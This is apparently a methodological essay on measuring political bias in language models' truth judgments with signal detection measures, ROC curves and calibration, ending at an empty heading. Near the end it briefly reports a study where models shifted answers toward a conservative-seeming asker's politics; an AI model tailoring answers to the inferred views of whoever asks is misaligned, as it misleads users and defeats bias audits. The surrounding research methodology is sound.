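A strong model may score perfectly on both sides of an easy test, with both gaps at zero, and still not be even-handed. A model that answers 100 out of 100 questions correctly could have a true error rate of up to about 3%, and those errors could all favour one side.

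Adding claims would help, but less than using harder ones would. A model that accepts 98% of true claims and 2% of false ones makes only about two mistakes per cell, and each z-score has almost four times the variance it would have at 84% and 16%. The same number of harder claims would move the rates away from the extremes, which would reduce the need for corrections and narrow the intervals, but the claims would still have to be equally hard on both sides.

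### The same calculation as a regression

*Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package*, a tutorial first published in 2017, points out that computing d′ and c by hand gives no measure of uncertainty, and that any later analysis of those numbers then treats them as exact. A probit regression estimates both measures and their standard errors in one step. It predicts a z-score for each answer, and the function Φ, which reverses z, turns that score into a probability:

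probability of answering "true" = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × truth + b₂ × lean + b₃ × truth × lean)

Let truth be +½ for true claims and −½ for false ones, and let lean be +½ for left-leaning claims and −½ for right-leaning ones. Each coefficient then equals one of the quantities already defined.

| Coefficient | What it equals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Average c for the two sides, with the sign reversed | 0 | 0 |
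| b₁ (truth) | Average d′ for the two sides | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| b₂ (lean) | Threshold gap | 0.58 | 0 |
| b₃ (truth × lean) | Sensitivity gap | 0 | 1.15 |

This follows from the scores for each cell. The score for true left-leaning claims, which is z(H) for the left, is b₀ + ½b₁ + ½b₂ + ¼b₃. The score for false left-leaning claims, which is z(FA) for the left, is b₀ − ½b₁ + ½b₂ − ¼b₃. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of b₁ + ½b₃ for the left. The same steps give b₁ − ½b₃ for the right, so the sensitivity gap is b₃.

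With no other predictors, the regression reproduces the margins of 0.30 and 0.61. Model B, the hypothetical model that judges right-leaning claims less well, has the same four rates in different cells, so its margins are the same. Its sensitivity gap is 1.15 ± 0.61, so 100 claims per cell are enough to detect it.

The meaning of b₂ depends on how truth is coded. Many researchers code false claims as 0 and true ones as 1, which is harmless in an ordinary regression. Here it makes b₂ the difference between the two sides' false-alarm rates on the z scale. For Model B that difference is z(0.10) − z(0.24), or −0.58. A researcher who read it as a threshold gap would report that Model B is biased against the left, although the model has no threshold gap.

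A regression can include more predictors, such as topic, date, negative wording or the apparent politics of the person asking. It also handles empty cells better in studies of people, because the estimate for a participant with no false alarms can draw on data from the other participants. With a single language model, there are no others to draw on. In a Bayesian regression, the prior (the range of values that the researcher treats as plausible in advance) then acts as the correction for empty cells, so its effect needs checking just as a correction's would.

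### Repeated runs are not new participants

If a model gives the same answer to a claim every time, running it ten times on the same 400 claims produces 4,000 answers but no more information than one run. Model A's correct margins would still be 0.30 for the threshold gap and 0.61 for the sensitivity gap. A regression that treated the 4,000 answers as independent would shrink these margins to about 0.10 and 0.19. The smaller margins describe the uncertainty in how the model would answer the same 400 claims again. Researchers usually want to know how it treats claims of this kind in general, and only more claims can narrow the margins on that.

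Psychologists call this mistake the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, describe it in research on lie detection, where participants watch videos and judge whether the speaker is lying. Some speakers look dishonest even when they tell the truth, so in a study with few speakers, one or two such speakers can create an apparent effect. Similarly, if three of the true right-leaning claims concern an obscure budget rule, the model may reject all three on every run, which can also create an apparent effect.

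Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend random effects, which give each judge and each item its own deviation from the average. The regression estimates how much those deviations vary and widens the intervals accordingly. With a language model, a random effect for each claim makes sense when the data contain several answers per claim, from repeated runs, different wordings or both orders of the options.

Such a regression changes the scale of d′, however. Its coefficients are in units of the model's run-to-run randomness, so they can be very large for a model that rarely changes its answer. If the claims' deviations have a standard deviation σ, dividing each coefficient by √(1 + σ²) restores the usual scale. For example, a truth coefficient of 6.3 with a σ of 3 corresponds to an ordinary d′ of 1.99, so reporting the unconverted coefficient as d′ would greatly overstate the model's ability to tell true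 claims from false ones.

Resampling is a simpler method. The researcher draws claims at random from each cell, with replacement, until the sample has as many claims as the cell. All the answers to a drawn claim stay together. The researcher then recomputes both gaps and repeats the process a few thousand times, and the spread of the recomputed gaps gives the margins. If each false claim is a distortion of a particular true one, the researcher should draw the two as a pair, because a model that knows the fact will probably get both right.

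Testing more models doesn't replace testing more claims either. If twenty models judge the same 400 claims, they all judge the same claim about an obscure budget rule, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistake on it.

### Pooling easy and hard claims

Even with a large number of claims, pooling those of unequal difficulty can distort d′. Suppose a model has no response bias and a d′ of 2 on every left-leaning topic. On right-leaning claims, its d′ is 3 for the half about taxes and 1 for the half about policing, so the average is 2 on both sides. The model accepts 93% of the true right-leaning claims about taxes and 69% of those about policing. Pooled, it accepts 81% of the true right-leaning claims and 19% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of 1.77. The researcher would therefore find a sensitivity gap of 0.23 between two sides with the same average.

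The pooled value is too low because z rises more steeply near the extremes, so the z-score of an average rate is closer to zero than the average of the z-scores. Zloteanu and Vuorre cite earlier work showing that averaging over people and items also biases estimates of d′ downwards, however much data the researcher collects, and makes them look more certain than they are. In a test of one model, the researcher can correct this by including topic and its interaction with truth in the regression, or by computing d′ for each topic and then averaging.

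### A worked case from Argentina

In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Agustín Perez Santangelo and Guillermo Solovey fitted a regression of this kind to the answers of 1,353 Argentine voters, 722 of whom supported the centre-left coalition and 631 the centre-right one. The participants judged 30 statements by politicians. The fact-checking organisation Chequeado had found half of the statements true and half false. The journal accepted the researchers' plan, including their hypotheses, model and standard of evidence, before they collected the data.

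A separate sample of about 1,200 people rated how well each statement fitted the views of each coalition's voters. The difference between the two ratings placed the statement on a left-right scale. Reversing the sign for centre-left voters gave the statement's concordance with each participant's politics. A test of a language model could use the same kind of graded score instead of a left or right label.

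Perez Santangelo and Solovey chose their sample size by simulating data with effects like those in earlier research, fitting their regression, and increasing the number of participants until the simulated evidence for every hypothesis was strong, which took 1,200 people. They also confirmed that the regression recovered the effects they had built into simulated data. Both methods would work for a test of a language model, with claims taking the place of participants.

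The regression included random effects for participants and statements on both d′ and c. The table shows the estimated change, with 95% intervals, for each additional standard deviation of concordance or of the participant's score on a test of reflective thinking.

| Predictor | Change in c, as the researchers coded it | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | −0.663 (−0.685 to −0.640) | 0.076 (0.046 to 0.106) |
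| Reflection | 0.039 (0.006 to 0.072) | 0.016 (−0.015 to 0.046) |

Concordance had a very large effect on the threshold. If half of the participants would accept a false statement of average concordance, about 75% would accept one a standard deviation more concordant, and about 25% would accept one a standard deviation less concordant. This bias was not reliably stronger in more reflective people (the interaction was −0.016, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.006).

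The published equation codes truth as 0 or 1, so its c is −z(FA) rather than the distance from the midpoint. Subtracting half of the change in d′ converts an effect on the published c to an effect on the midpoint c. The effect of concordance barely changes, at about −0.70, while the effect of reflection drops from 0.039 to about 0.031. The finding that reflective people are more sceptical is therefore a little weaker than the published figure suggests, because part of that figure could come from better discernment.

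People were also slightly better at judging statements that suited their politics. The researchers had not planned to test this, and the effect is about a ninth the size of the effect on c. They could detect it because they had roughly 40,000 judgments. With a tenth as many participants, the interval would have run from about −0.02 to 0.17, and the study would have found bias but no difference in ability, as other studies have.

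The interval for Model A's sensitivity gap and the Argentine interval for reflection and d′ both include zero, but the Argentine one lies entirely within ±0.05. Perez Santangelo and Solovey concluded only that they had no reliable evidence of an effect. They could also have concluded that any effect was small.

The interval around the main result, −0.685 to −0.640, may be too narrow. The regression allowed statements to differ in how true they seemed and how easy they were to judge, but it assumed that concordance affected belief in every statement equally. If some statements divide the parties more than others, a different set of 30 statements could give an effect well outside that interval. Sultan and colleagues let every effect vary between studies, which helps explain why their interval for congruence was wider even though they had six times as many judgments.

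On the same scale, the Argentine effect is also more than four times as large as the meta-analysis's. One possible reason is that participants in the Argentine study saw each politician's name and photograph, so they could accept or reject a statement because of who had made it. The meta-analysis used news headlines and had GPT-4 rate their political lean, which may have made its measure of congruence less precise.

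## Using the model's confidence: ROC curves and calibration

A yes/no test gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate for each lean. With graded scores, such as the log-odds of "true" against "false" or a probability that the model states, a researcher can calculate what the two rates would have been at every other threshold and check the assumption of equally wide bell curves. The researcher can also check whether 80% of the claims that a model gives an 80% chance of being true are true, and whether this holds equally for left-leaning and right-leaning claims.

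### One curve for each lean

An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off on the scores. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If the scores for true claims and for false claims are normally distributed with equal variance, AUC is Φ(d′/√2).

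Model A, the hypothetical model with a threshold gap and no sensitivity gap, has an AUC of 0.92 for both left-leaning and right-leaning claims. Its two ROC curves coincide, but its thresholds for the two sides fall at different points on the shared curve. Model B, which judges right-leaning claims less well, has two different curves, with an AUC of 0.97 for left-leaning claims and 0.84 for right-leaning ones.

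AUC computed separately for each lean therefore cannot detect a threshold gap. Comparing claims across leans reveals it. In model A, a true left-leaning claim outscores a false right-leaning one 97% of the time, but a true right-leaning claim outscores a false left-leaning one only 84% of the time. These two figures would be equal for an even-handed model.

Graded scores also provide more information per claim. With 100 claims per cell, the margin of error on model A's sensitivity gap was 0.61. If the model's log-odds are normally distributed, using them directly would reduce that margin to about 0.48, as much as 60% more claims would.

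### When the two bell curves differ in width

To check whether the two distributions have equal spread, the researcher plots z(H) against z(FA) at each of the same cut-offs. If both distributions are normal, the points fall on a straight line. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation of the false claims' scores divided by that of the true claims' scores. A slope of 1 means equal spread, and a slope below 1 means the true claims' scores are more spread out. The plot depends only on how the scores rank the claims, so stretching the scale doesn't affect it.

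When the slope isn't 1, the usual replacement for d′ is d_a:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (the value of z(H) where z(FA) is 0)

The measure d_a is the distance between the two centres divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. It equals d′ when s is 1. If the scores are normal, AUC is Φ(d_a/√2) for any s.

A d′ computed from a single point on the ROC curve can vary with the threshold. Suppose a model's confidence scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for false claims, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for true claims. The distributions, and therefore the ROC curves, are the same for left- and right-leaning claims, but the model uses a higher threshold for calling right-leaning claims true.

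| Lean | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 84% | 31% | 1.50 | −0.25 | 1.57 |
| Right | 1.5 | 63% | 7% | 1.83 | 0.58 | 1.57 |

A yes/no test would show a real threshold gap of 0.83 and a spurious sensitivity gap of −0.33. The model would look better at judging right-leaning claims only because it is stricter with them. The error equals (1 − s) times the difference between the two values of z(FA), so if the slope s were above 1, the stricter side would look worse instead.

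Unequal spreads can also distort c. Suppose that, for both leans, the cut-off is halfway between the centres of the true and false distributions, one unit from each. The standard deviation is 2 for true right-leaning claims, perhaps because some are famous and others very obscure, and 1 for each of the other groups. The model accepts 84% of left-leaning truths but 69% of right-leaning ones, and 16% of falsehoods for both leans. Calculating c from a single point per lean gives a threshold gap of 0.25, although the cut-off is in the same place. The full curves give a d_a of 2.00 on the left and 1.26 on the right, and show that the difference is in the spread.

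### Cacioli's measurements

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, March 2026) examines whether real models have unequal spreads. Cacioli put 8,000 factual questions to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base, which is the same Llama model before instruction tuning. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 trials. The graded score was the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer.

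Here the models wrote their own answers instead of judging supplied claims. A program marked each answer right or wrong, and the ROC curve showed how well the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones. A high d_a therefore means that a model's confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is right. Since the models answered every question, c does not represent a threshold for accepting claims.

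The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, with a reported range of 0.52 to 0.84. Cacioli suggests that right answers run from the very well known to the barely known, while wrong answers cluster in between.

The study's best-known comparison is between Llama-3-Instruct and Mistral. Llama-3 had the lower calibration error, a measure explained below, but Mistral had the higher d_a. Cacioli concluded that Mistral was the better discriminator and needed only a different criterion. That conclusion has not held up. In July, Cacioli published a revised version of a follow-up, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), which rescored the same trials.

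| Model, at temperature 1 | Calibration error, March | d_a, March | AUC, March | d_a, July | AUC, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.089 | 1.39 | 0.77 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | 0.112 | 1.97 | 0.71 | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Mistral's d_a and AUC were already inconsistent in the March figures. If scores are normally distributed, its d_a of 1.97 implies an AUC of about 0.92, but its reported AUC was 0.71, lower than Llama-3's. Cacioli had warned that bins with little data were inflating Mistral's d_a. In the July figures, d_a and AUC are consistent, and both are higher for Llama-3 than for Mistral.

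The automated marking was a larger problem. When Cacioli checked it against 1,200 human judgments, the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's because it failed to recognise right answers inside longer sentences. Correcting this raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points. Marking errors could produce a political gap in the same way, for instance if a model hedges more on right-leaning claims and the program marks hedged answers less accurately.

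The slopes also changed. In July they ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 on the main question set, and Llama-3-Base went from 0.78 in March to the highest slope, 1.18. The uncorrected marks give nearly the same figure for that model, so the change probably comes from how Cacioli grouped the scores. Unequal spread still looks common, but we can't assume its direction.

Temperature also did not act as a pure threshold control, as Cacioli had expected it to. In the March analysis, raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 moved Llama-3-Base's c from −2.51 to −1.43 but also raised its AUC from 0.75 to 0.86, while accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes which answer the model writes as well as how probable that answer is. In the July analysis, which used a different measure and a narrower range of temperatures, confidence stayed about equally informative in three of four models, with Llama-3-Base the exception.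 This problem does not arise when the model gives a one-word verdict on a supplied claim, because temperature then only divides the log-odds by a constant, which preserves their order.

Prompts that urged caution moved c by at most 0.11 and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. Instructions can therefore reduce discrimination, though they mostly left it intact in the refusal study by Gupta and Tanwisuth. Correct answers that the model hadn't written scored no higher than its own wrong answers in Cacioli's test. A text's probability partly reflects how natural the wording is for the model, so a test of political claims should use the probability of the model's verdict, not that of the claim's wording.

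Researchers who study a model's confidence in its own verdicts need to account for d′. Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that a judge with a low d′ has less information to base its confidence on. If a model's confidence separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones less well for right-leaning claims, the difference may only reflect the gap in d′.

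### Calibration

Let q be the probability a model assigns to a claim being true. The model is calibrated if, among claims given the same q, the share that are true equals q. A reliability diagram sorts claims into bins by q and plots the share of true claims in each bin against the bin's average q. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between the share true and the average q, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

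ECE = Σ (claims in bin / all claims) × |share true in bin − average q in bin|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (q − y)², where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better.

Neither calibration nor discrimination guarantees the other. A model that answers "50%" to every claim in a half-true set has an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that always predicting the overall average can push ECE towards zero, and contrast ECE with the Brier score, which would be a poor 0.25 in this example. Servajean and Servajean describe the reverse case, a judge who is 100% confident when right and 99% confident when wrong. The judge's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly but are badly calibrated.

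Calibration measures can also fail to detect a political lean. Suppose model A gives a 95% probability to every claim it accepts and 5% to every claim it rejects.

| What model A states | Left-leaning claims | Right-leaning claims |
|---|---|---|
| 95% likely to be true | 90 of 114 true (79%) | 76 of 86 true (88%) |
| 5% likely to be true | 10 of 86 true (12%) | 24 of 114 true (21%) |

The model has an expected calibration error of 0.12 and a Brier score of 0.16 for both left-leaning and right-leaning claims. Its lean shows only if the researcher keeps the sign of the errors. On average, the model overstates the chance that left-leaning claims are true by 6 percentage points and understates it by 6 points for right-leaning claims.

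Most studies instead measure the model's confidence that its own answer is right, which makes the lean even harder to detect. Model A is right 83% of the time on both left-leaning and right-leaning claims. If it stated 83% confidence in every answer, its ECE by this measure would be zero for both groups, even though the threshold gap would still be 0.58.

### Recalibrating each side separately

A regression fitted once for each lean brings the difference out:

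logit P(true) = a + b × logit(q)

Here logit(q) is the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), and P(true) is the actual chance that a claim with that q is true. If a is 0 and b is 1, the model's probabilities need no correction. A positive a means that the model's probabilities are too low for claims of that lean, and a negative a means that they are too high. A b below 1 means that the model is overconfident, because the correction pulls q back towards 50%.

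Model A states only two probabilities, 95% and 5%, so we can calculate a and b by hand from its table. The logits of these probabilities are 2.94 and −2.94. For left-leaning claims, the actual odds are 90 to 24 among those accepted and 10 to 76 among those rejected, with logits of 1.32 and −2.03. Half the difference between these logits, divided by 2.94, gives a b of 0.57, and their average gives an a of −0.35. The same steps for right-leaning claims give a b of 0.57 and an a of +0.35. The model is therefore equally overconfident on both sides, but its probabilities lean too high for left-leaning claims and too low for right-leaning ones. The difference in a is 0.71, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.56.

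The corrected probabilities are the percentages in the table, and all of them fall on the same side of 50% as before. Recalibration has therefore made the model's confidence match its accuracy without changing any verdicts. It couldn't have singled out accepted claims to reconsider, because the model assigns 95% to all of them.

With finer scores, a equals d′ × c if the curves are normal and equally wide, half the claims are true, and the model accepts a claim whenever q is above 50%. For model A, that makes a −0.57 on the left and +0.57 on the right. The two-value version gave smaller values because it discards most of the information. If b is 0.6, claims on the left have an even chance of being true when the model's stated confidence is 72%, and claims on the right when it is 28%. Moving the cut-offs to these values puts both thresholds at the midpoint and closes the gap between them.

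A difference in sensitivity between left- and right-leaning claims appears as a difference in b. If model B's log-odds rise equally fast with apparent truth for both kinds of claim, its b for right-leaning claims will be about 55% of its b for left-leaning ones, because it expresses the same confidence with weaker discrimination. Recalibration would make B's confidence about right-leaning claims less extreme but would not change the order in which B ranks them, so the AUC for each lean would stay the same.

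Unlike d′ and c, a depends on the base rate. Suppose an even-handed model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated for sets in which half the claims are true. On a set where 70% of left-leaning claims and 40% of right-leaning claims are true, a would be 1.25 higher for the left, as though the model were biased against left-leaning claims. This is another reason to use sets in which half of each side's claims are true.

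### What is known about models' calibration

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). One of its methods, now called P(True), shows a model a proposed answer and measures the probability it assigns to "true", which is very similar to testing a model on political claims. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes the finding as a partial success, since the models' confidence was higher for correct answers, but not reliably so.

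Later work has mostly found that post-training worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared raw and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. Average ECE rose from 0.06 in the raw models to 0.22 in the post-trained models in normal use, although accuracy improved. The models were also 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user, depending on how the researchers asked. A political claim should therefore appear in the user's message, where this inflation is smaller.

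The damage to calibration depends on the kind of post-training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning degraded a small Qwen model's calibration, and that further training on worked examples then lowered its ECE to 0.034, with an AUC of 0.88.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust a model's stated confidence or the probabilities it assigns to its words. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the result of this comparison can depend on the prompt. They held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average probability of the answer's words rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which measure had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). Recalibration fitted under one prompt may therefore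 be wrong under another.

Kim and Kang found stated confidence to be a weak guide to whether supplied answers, which are closer to claims, are correct. A correct answer got only 0.06 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs the two got the same confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. When scores cluster like this, an ROC curve has few distinct points, so log-odds are the better choice where a researcher can get them.

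Larger models can do better when they state their confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 private questions to 15 models. They stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but it and the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, both had Brier scores of 0.103. A human tester better illustrates the difference between accuracy and calibration, with a Brier score of 0.105 but 70.5% accuracy, compared with Gemini's 82.7%. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing and stating 25% confidence each time.

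Difficulty is a serious confounder when comparing leans. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models, whose stated confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest version of one task, they stated 34% confidence when the true chance was about 10%. If a test's right-leaning claims are harder than its left-leaning ones, models will be more overconfident on the right-leaning claims, with a lower b, even if the claims' politics have no effect.

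No published study appears to report a language model's calibration separately for left-leaning and right-leaning claims. The closest is *Polistemics* (2026), which compares answers about German and Dutch parties and includes a score for "epistemic calibration". This score measures whether an answer's certainty fits the documents supplied with the question, not whether confidence matches truth. Overall scores were nearly even across the German parties when the documents were good, but when the needed information was missing, one model's answers about the left-wing party Die Linke scored 28 points below its answers about the others.

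*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that several open reward models, which rate answers during the training of other models, gave higher scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning statements on the same topics. But the statements didn't have true and false versions, so the scores can't be used to calculate hit rates or draw a reliability diagram.

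In *The Political (A)Symmetry of Metacognitive Insight Into Detecting Misinformation*, Geers, Fischer and colleagues followed 1,191 Americans who judged political statements and rated their confidence over as many as 12 rounds. After allowing for d′, Republicans' confidence was not credibly worse than Democrats' at tracking their own mistakes. For a language model, the equivalent comparison would be between claims of different political lean rather than between groups of judges. Most of the data may already exist, since the regression needs only the model's log-odds for claims whose truth and lean are known.

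## What a threshold gap can and cannot tell about its cause

A threshold gap can have either of two causes. The model may apply a double standard, accepting a claim that helps the left and rejecting one that helps the right when both seem equally true to it. Or left-leaning claims may seem truer to the model. Both could produce the same hits and false alarms, so a gap in c doesn't show that the model decides differently for the two sides.

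### Shifted evidence or a shifted threshold

Model A is a hypothetical model with a threshold gap of 0.58. Its true-claim and false-claim curves are 1.99 apart for both leans. Two explanations fit its answers exactly.

| Account | Lean | Centre of false claims | Centre of true claims | Threshold | Accepts, true | Accepts, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds | Left | −0.99 | 0.99 | −0.29 | 90% | 24% |
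| Two thresholds | Right | −0.99 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 76% | 10% |
| Shifted evidence | Left | −0.71 | 1.28 | 0 | 90% | 24% |
| Shifted evidence | Right | −1.28 | 0.71 | 0 | 76% | 10% |

In the second account, Model A applies one threshold to all claims, but each left-leaning claim seems 0.29 truer to it than it otherwise would, and each right-leaning claim 0.29 less true. Since c is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the curves, moving the curves up changes c in the same way as moving the threshold down. The model's log-odds don't show which account is correct, because they already include anything that makes the word "true" more likely.

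In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. Their simulated observers judged lines of 5 and 7 cm and answered "long" whenever a line looked longer than 6 cm. The illusion, modelled as a change of about 0.8 cm in apparent length, changed the bias measure c but not the sensitivity measure d′, even though the observers' decision rule stayed the same. When the simulation changed the decision rule instead, c and d′ were similar to the values the illusion had produced.

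When c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, an effect on only one curve changes both d′ and c. Witt and colleagues say instead that such an effect would appear in d′, leaving c to reflect decisions alone. But if only the true left-leaning claims seemed 0.5 truer, perhaps because the model had read them often, d′ for the left would rise by 0.5 and c would fall by 0.25, so a single cause would produce both a sensitivity gap and a threshold gap.

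Experiments with people show that the cause of a threshold gap is hard to identify. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, had 138 students judge whether lines were longer or shorter than a reference line. They biased one group with arrowheads, another by making one kind of line more common, and a third by punishing one kind of mistake more heavily. All three moved the criterion, by 0.67, 0.79 and 1.08 standard deviations respectively.

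On other trials, the students adjusted a new line to match the one they had just seen. They learned which task to do only after the first line had vanished. The arrowheads strongly affected the lengths they reproduced (1.29 standard deviations), but base rates and punishments barely did (0.15 and −0.12), so only the illusion had changed how long the lines looked. Comparing reaction times across the three groups provided some clues to the cause, but the reaction times within any one group weren't enough to identify it.

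Confidence ratings don't identify the cause of a threshold gap either. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025), by the same group, found that base rates and punishments also shift how confident people are. A decision bias can affect even people's reproductions of what they saw. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026), participants reproduced faint patterns on some trials and said whether a pattern was present on others. Base rates affected the reproductions when the researchers mixed the two tasks, but not when they removed the yes/no trials.

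A rough equivalent for a language model is to ask it how much the murder rate changed, instead of whether it is true that murders fell by 12%. If the model's estimates also favour the left, its lean isn't confined to how readily it answers "true". The 2026 result is a good reason to ask the two kinds of question in separate conversations.

### The most accurate threshold

A model may also have different priors for the two sides, where a prior is the probability it assigns to a claim being true before considering the evidence about that claim. To be right as often as possible, a judge should take the prior into account, and signal detection theory shows by how much.

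Let p be the prior, and put the midpoint between the two curves at 0, so that their centres are at −d′/2 and +d′/2. At a level of apparent truth x, the true-claim curve is e^(d′x) times as high as the false-claim curve. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds, p/(1 − p), gives the odds that the claim is true. The judge should accept the claim when these odds are above 1:

e^(d′x) × p/(1 − p) > 1

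Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the threshold that maximises accuracy:

c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The next table assumes that the prior is correct, so that p is also the share of claims that are true.

| Prior | d′ | Best threshold | Accepts, true | Accepts, false | Accuracy | Accuracy with threshold at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | −0.42 | 92% | 28% | 86% | 84% |
| 70% | 1 | −0.85 | 91% | 64% | 75% | 69% |
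| 50% | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |

A model with priors of 70% for left-leaning claims and 50% for right-leaning ones would have a threshold gap of 0.42 if its d′ were 2 and 0.85 if its d′ were 1. The priors are the same in both cases, but they have more influence at the lower d′, where the evidence is weaker.

Sensitivity and threshold can therefore be linked in practice, although the formulas separate them. Suppose a model has a prior of 70% that a claim from either side is true, but its d′ is 2 for left-leaning claims and 1 for right-leaning ones. Its best thresholds are −0.42 for left-leaning claims and −0.85 for right-leaning ones, a gap of −0.42. The model appears to favour the right, although its prior is the same for both sides.

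Multiplying each c by its d′ removes this effect. The product is ln β, which *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) recommends for comparing judges who differ in sensitivity. In the last example, ln β is −0.85 for both sides. A researcher with results for several topics can also plot c against d′. If a fixed prior is the cause, one side's topics should fall along a single curve, with c approaching zero as d′ rises. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a drug study in monkeys, calls this curve the "line of optimal response".

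The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a false claim is k times as bad as rejecting a true one, the best threshold is c* = ln[k(1 − p)/p] / d′. A model with even priors and a d′ of 2 would have a threshold gap of 0.42 if its training had penalized accepting a right-leaning falsehood 2.33 times as heavily as rejecting a right-leaning truth. Priors of 70% and 50% would produce the same gap.

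People often miss the best threshold. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which recognising a high tone earned four times as much as recognising a low one. The best criterion was about −0.4, but healthy participants averaged −0.13, and those with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05. Language models can also miss the best threshold, in either direction. When Laubrock told models what share of texts were AI-written, the raw models reacted too little and most of the post-trained ones reacted too much.

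### Where a gap could come from

**Accurate priors.** A model may have learned that one side's sources make more false claims. Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds rate Republicans' posts inaccurate more often, as Grok and Perplexity do. Hegemann, in a study of fact-checking strategies, cites evidence that conservative users of X are much more likely to share links to low-quality sources. A model could apply what it learned about such sources to any claim that sounds like theirs.

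But we can't assume that a model's priors are accurate. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. There is also no single correct prior, since most claims in a newspaper may be true while most of the posts that people ask a chatbot to check are false.

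A threshold gap may come from skewed training text. If the text repeats one side's account of an event more often, the model may rate all of that side's claims about the event as more likely to be true, including the false ones. Studies of models' opinions disagree about how far raw models lean before post-training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that raw models' policy recommendations mostly leaned left, though less than chat models' did. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* cites earlier work in which raw models started further right and moved left with later training.

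AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, compared two models built from the same raw Llama model with different post-training. They gave each model fact-checked claims from posters with randomly assigned profiles. An open recipe called Tülu 3 made the model more likely to doubt posters with service or manual jobs, by less than one percentage point, while Meta's own post-training did not.

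They also labelled some posters "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican" in a test with 552 politically neutral claims. Post-training increased doubt of the Republican posters relative to the Democratic ones by 0.021 in Meta's model and 0.064 in the Tülu model, but decreased it by 0.024 in OLMo 2. These changes are on the z scale, like c, and are much smaller than Model A's gap of 0.58. Training also changed the models' reactions to a favourite-colour emoji by as much as 0.029, so only the Tülu change is clearly larger than meaningless drift.

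Post-training may teach a model to be cautious about subjects such as vaccines or election fraud, where developers worry about misinformation. This caution would act like a larger penalty for accepting false claims. If a test's right-leaning claims concern those subjects more often than its left-leaning claims do, the model will show a threshold gap even if it treats both sides' claims about the same subject alike.

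Who appears to be asking may matter too. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, presenting the asker as a researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation moved models' survey answers well to the right of their default. An asker from the liberal Center for American Progress got nearly the same answers as an academic with no stated politics.

### Reward models trained on truth

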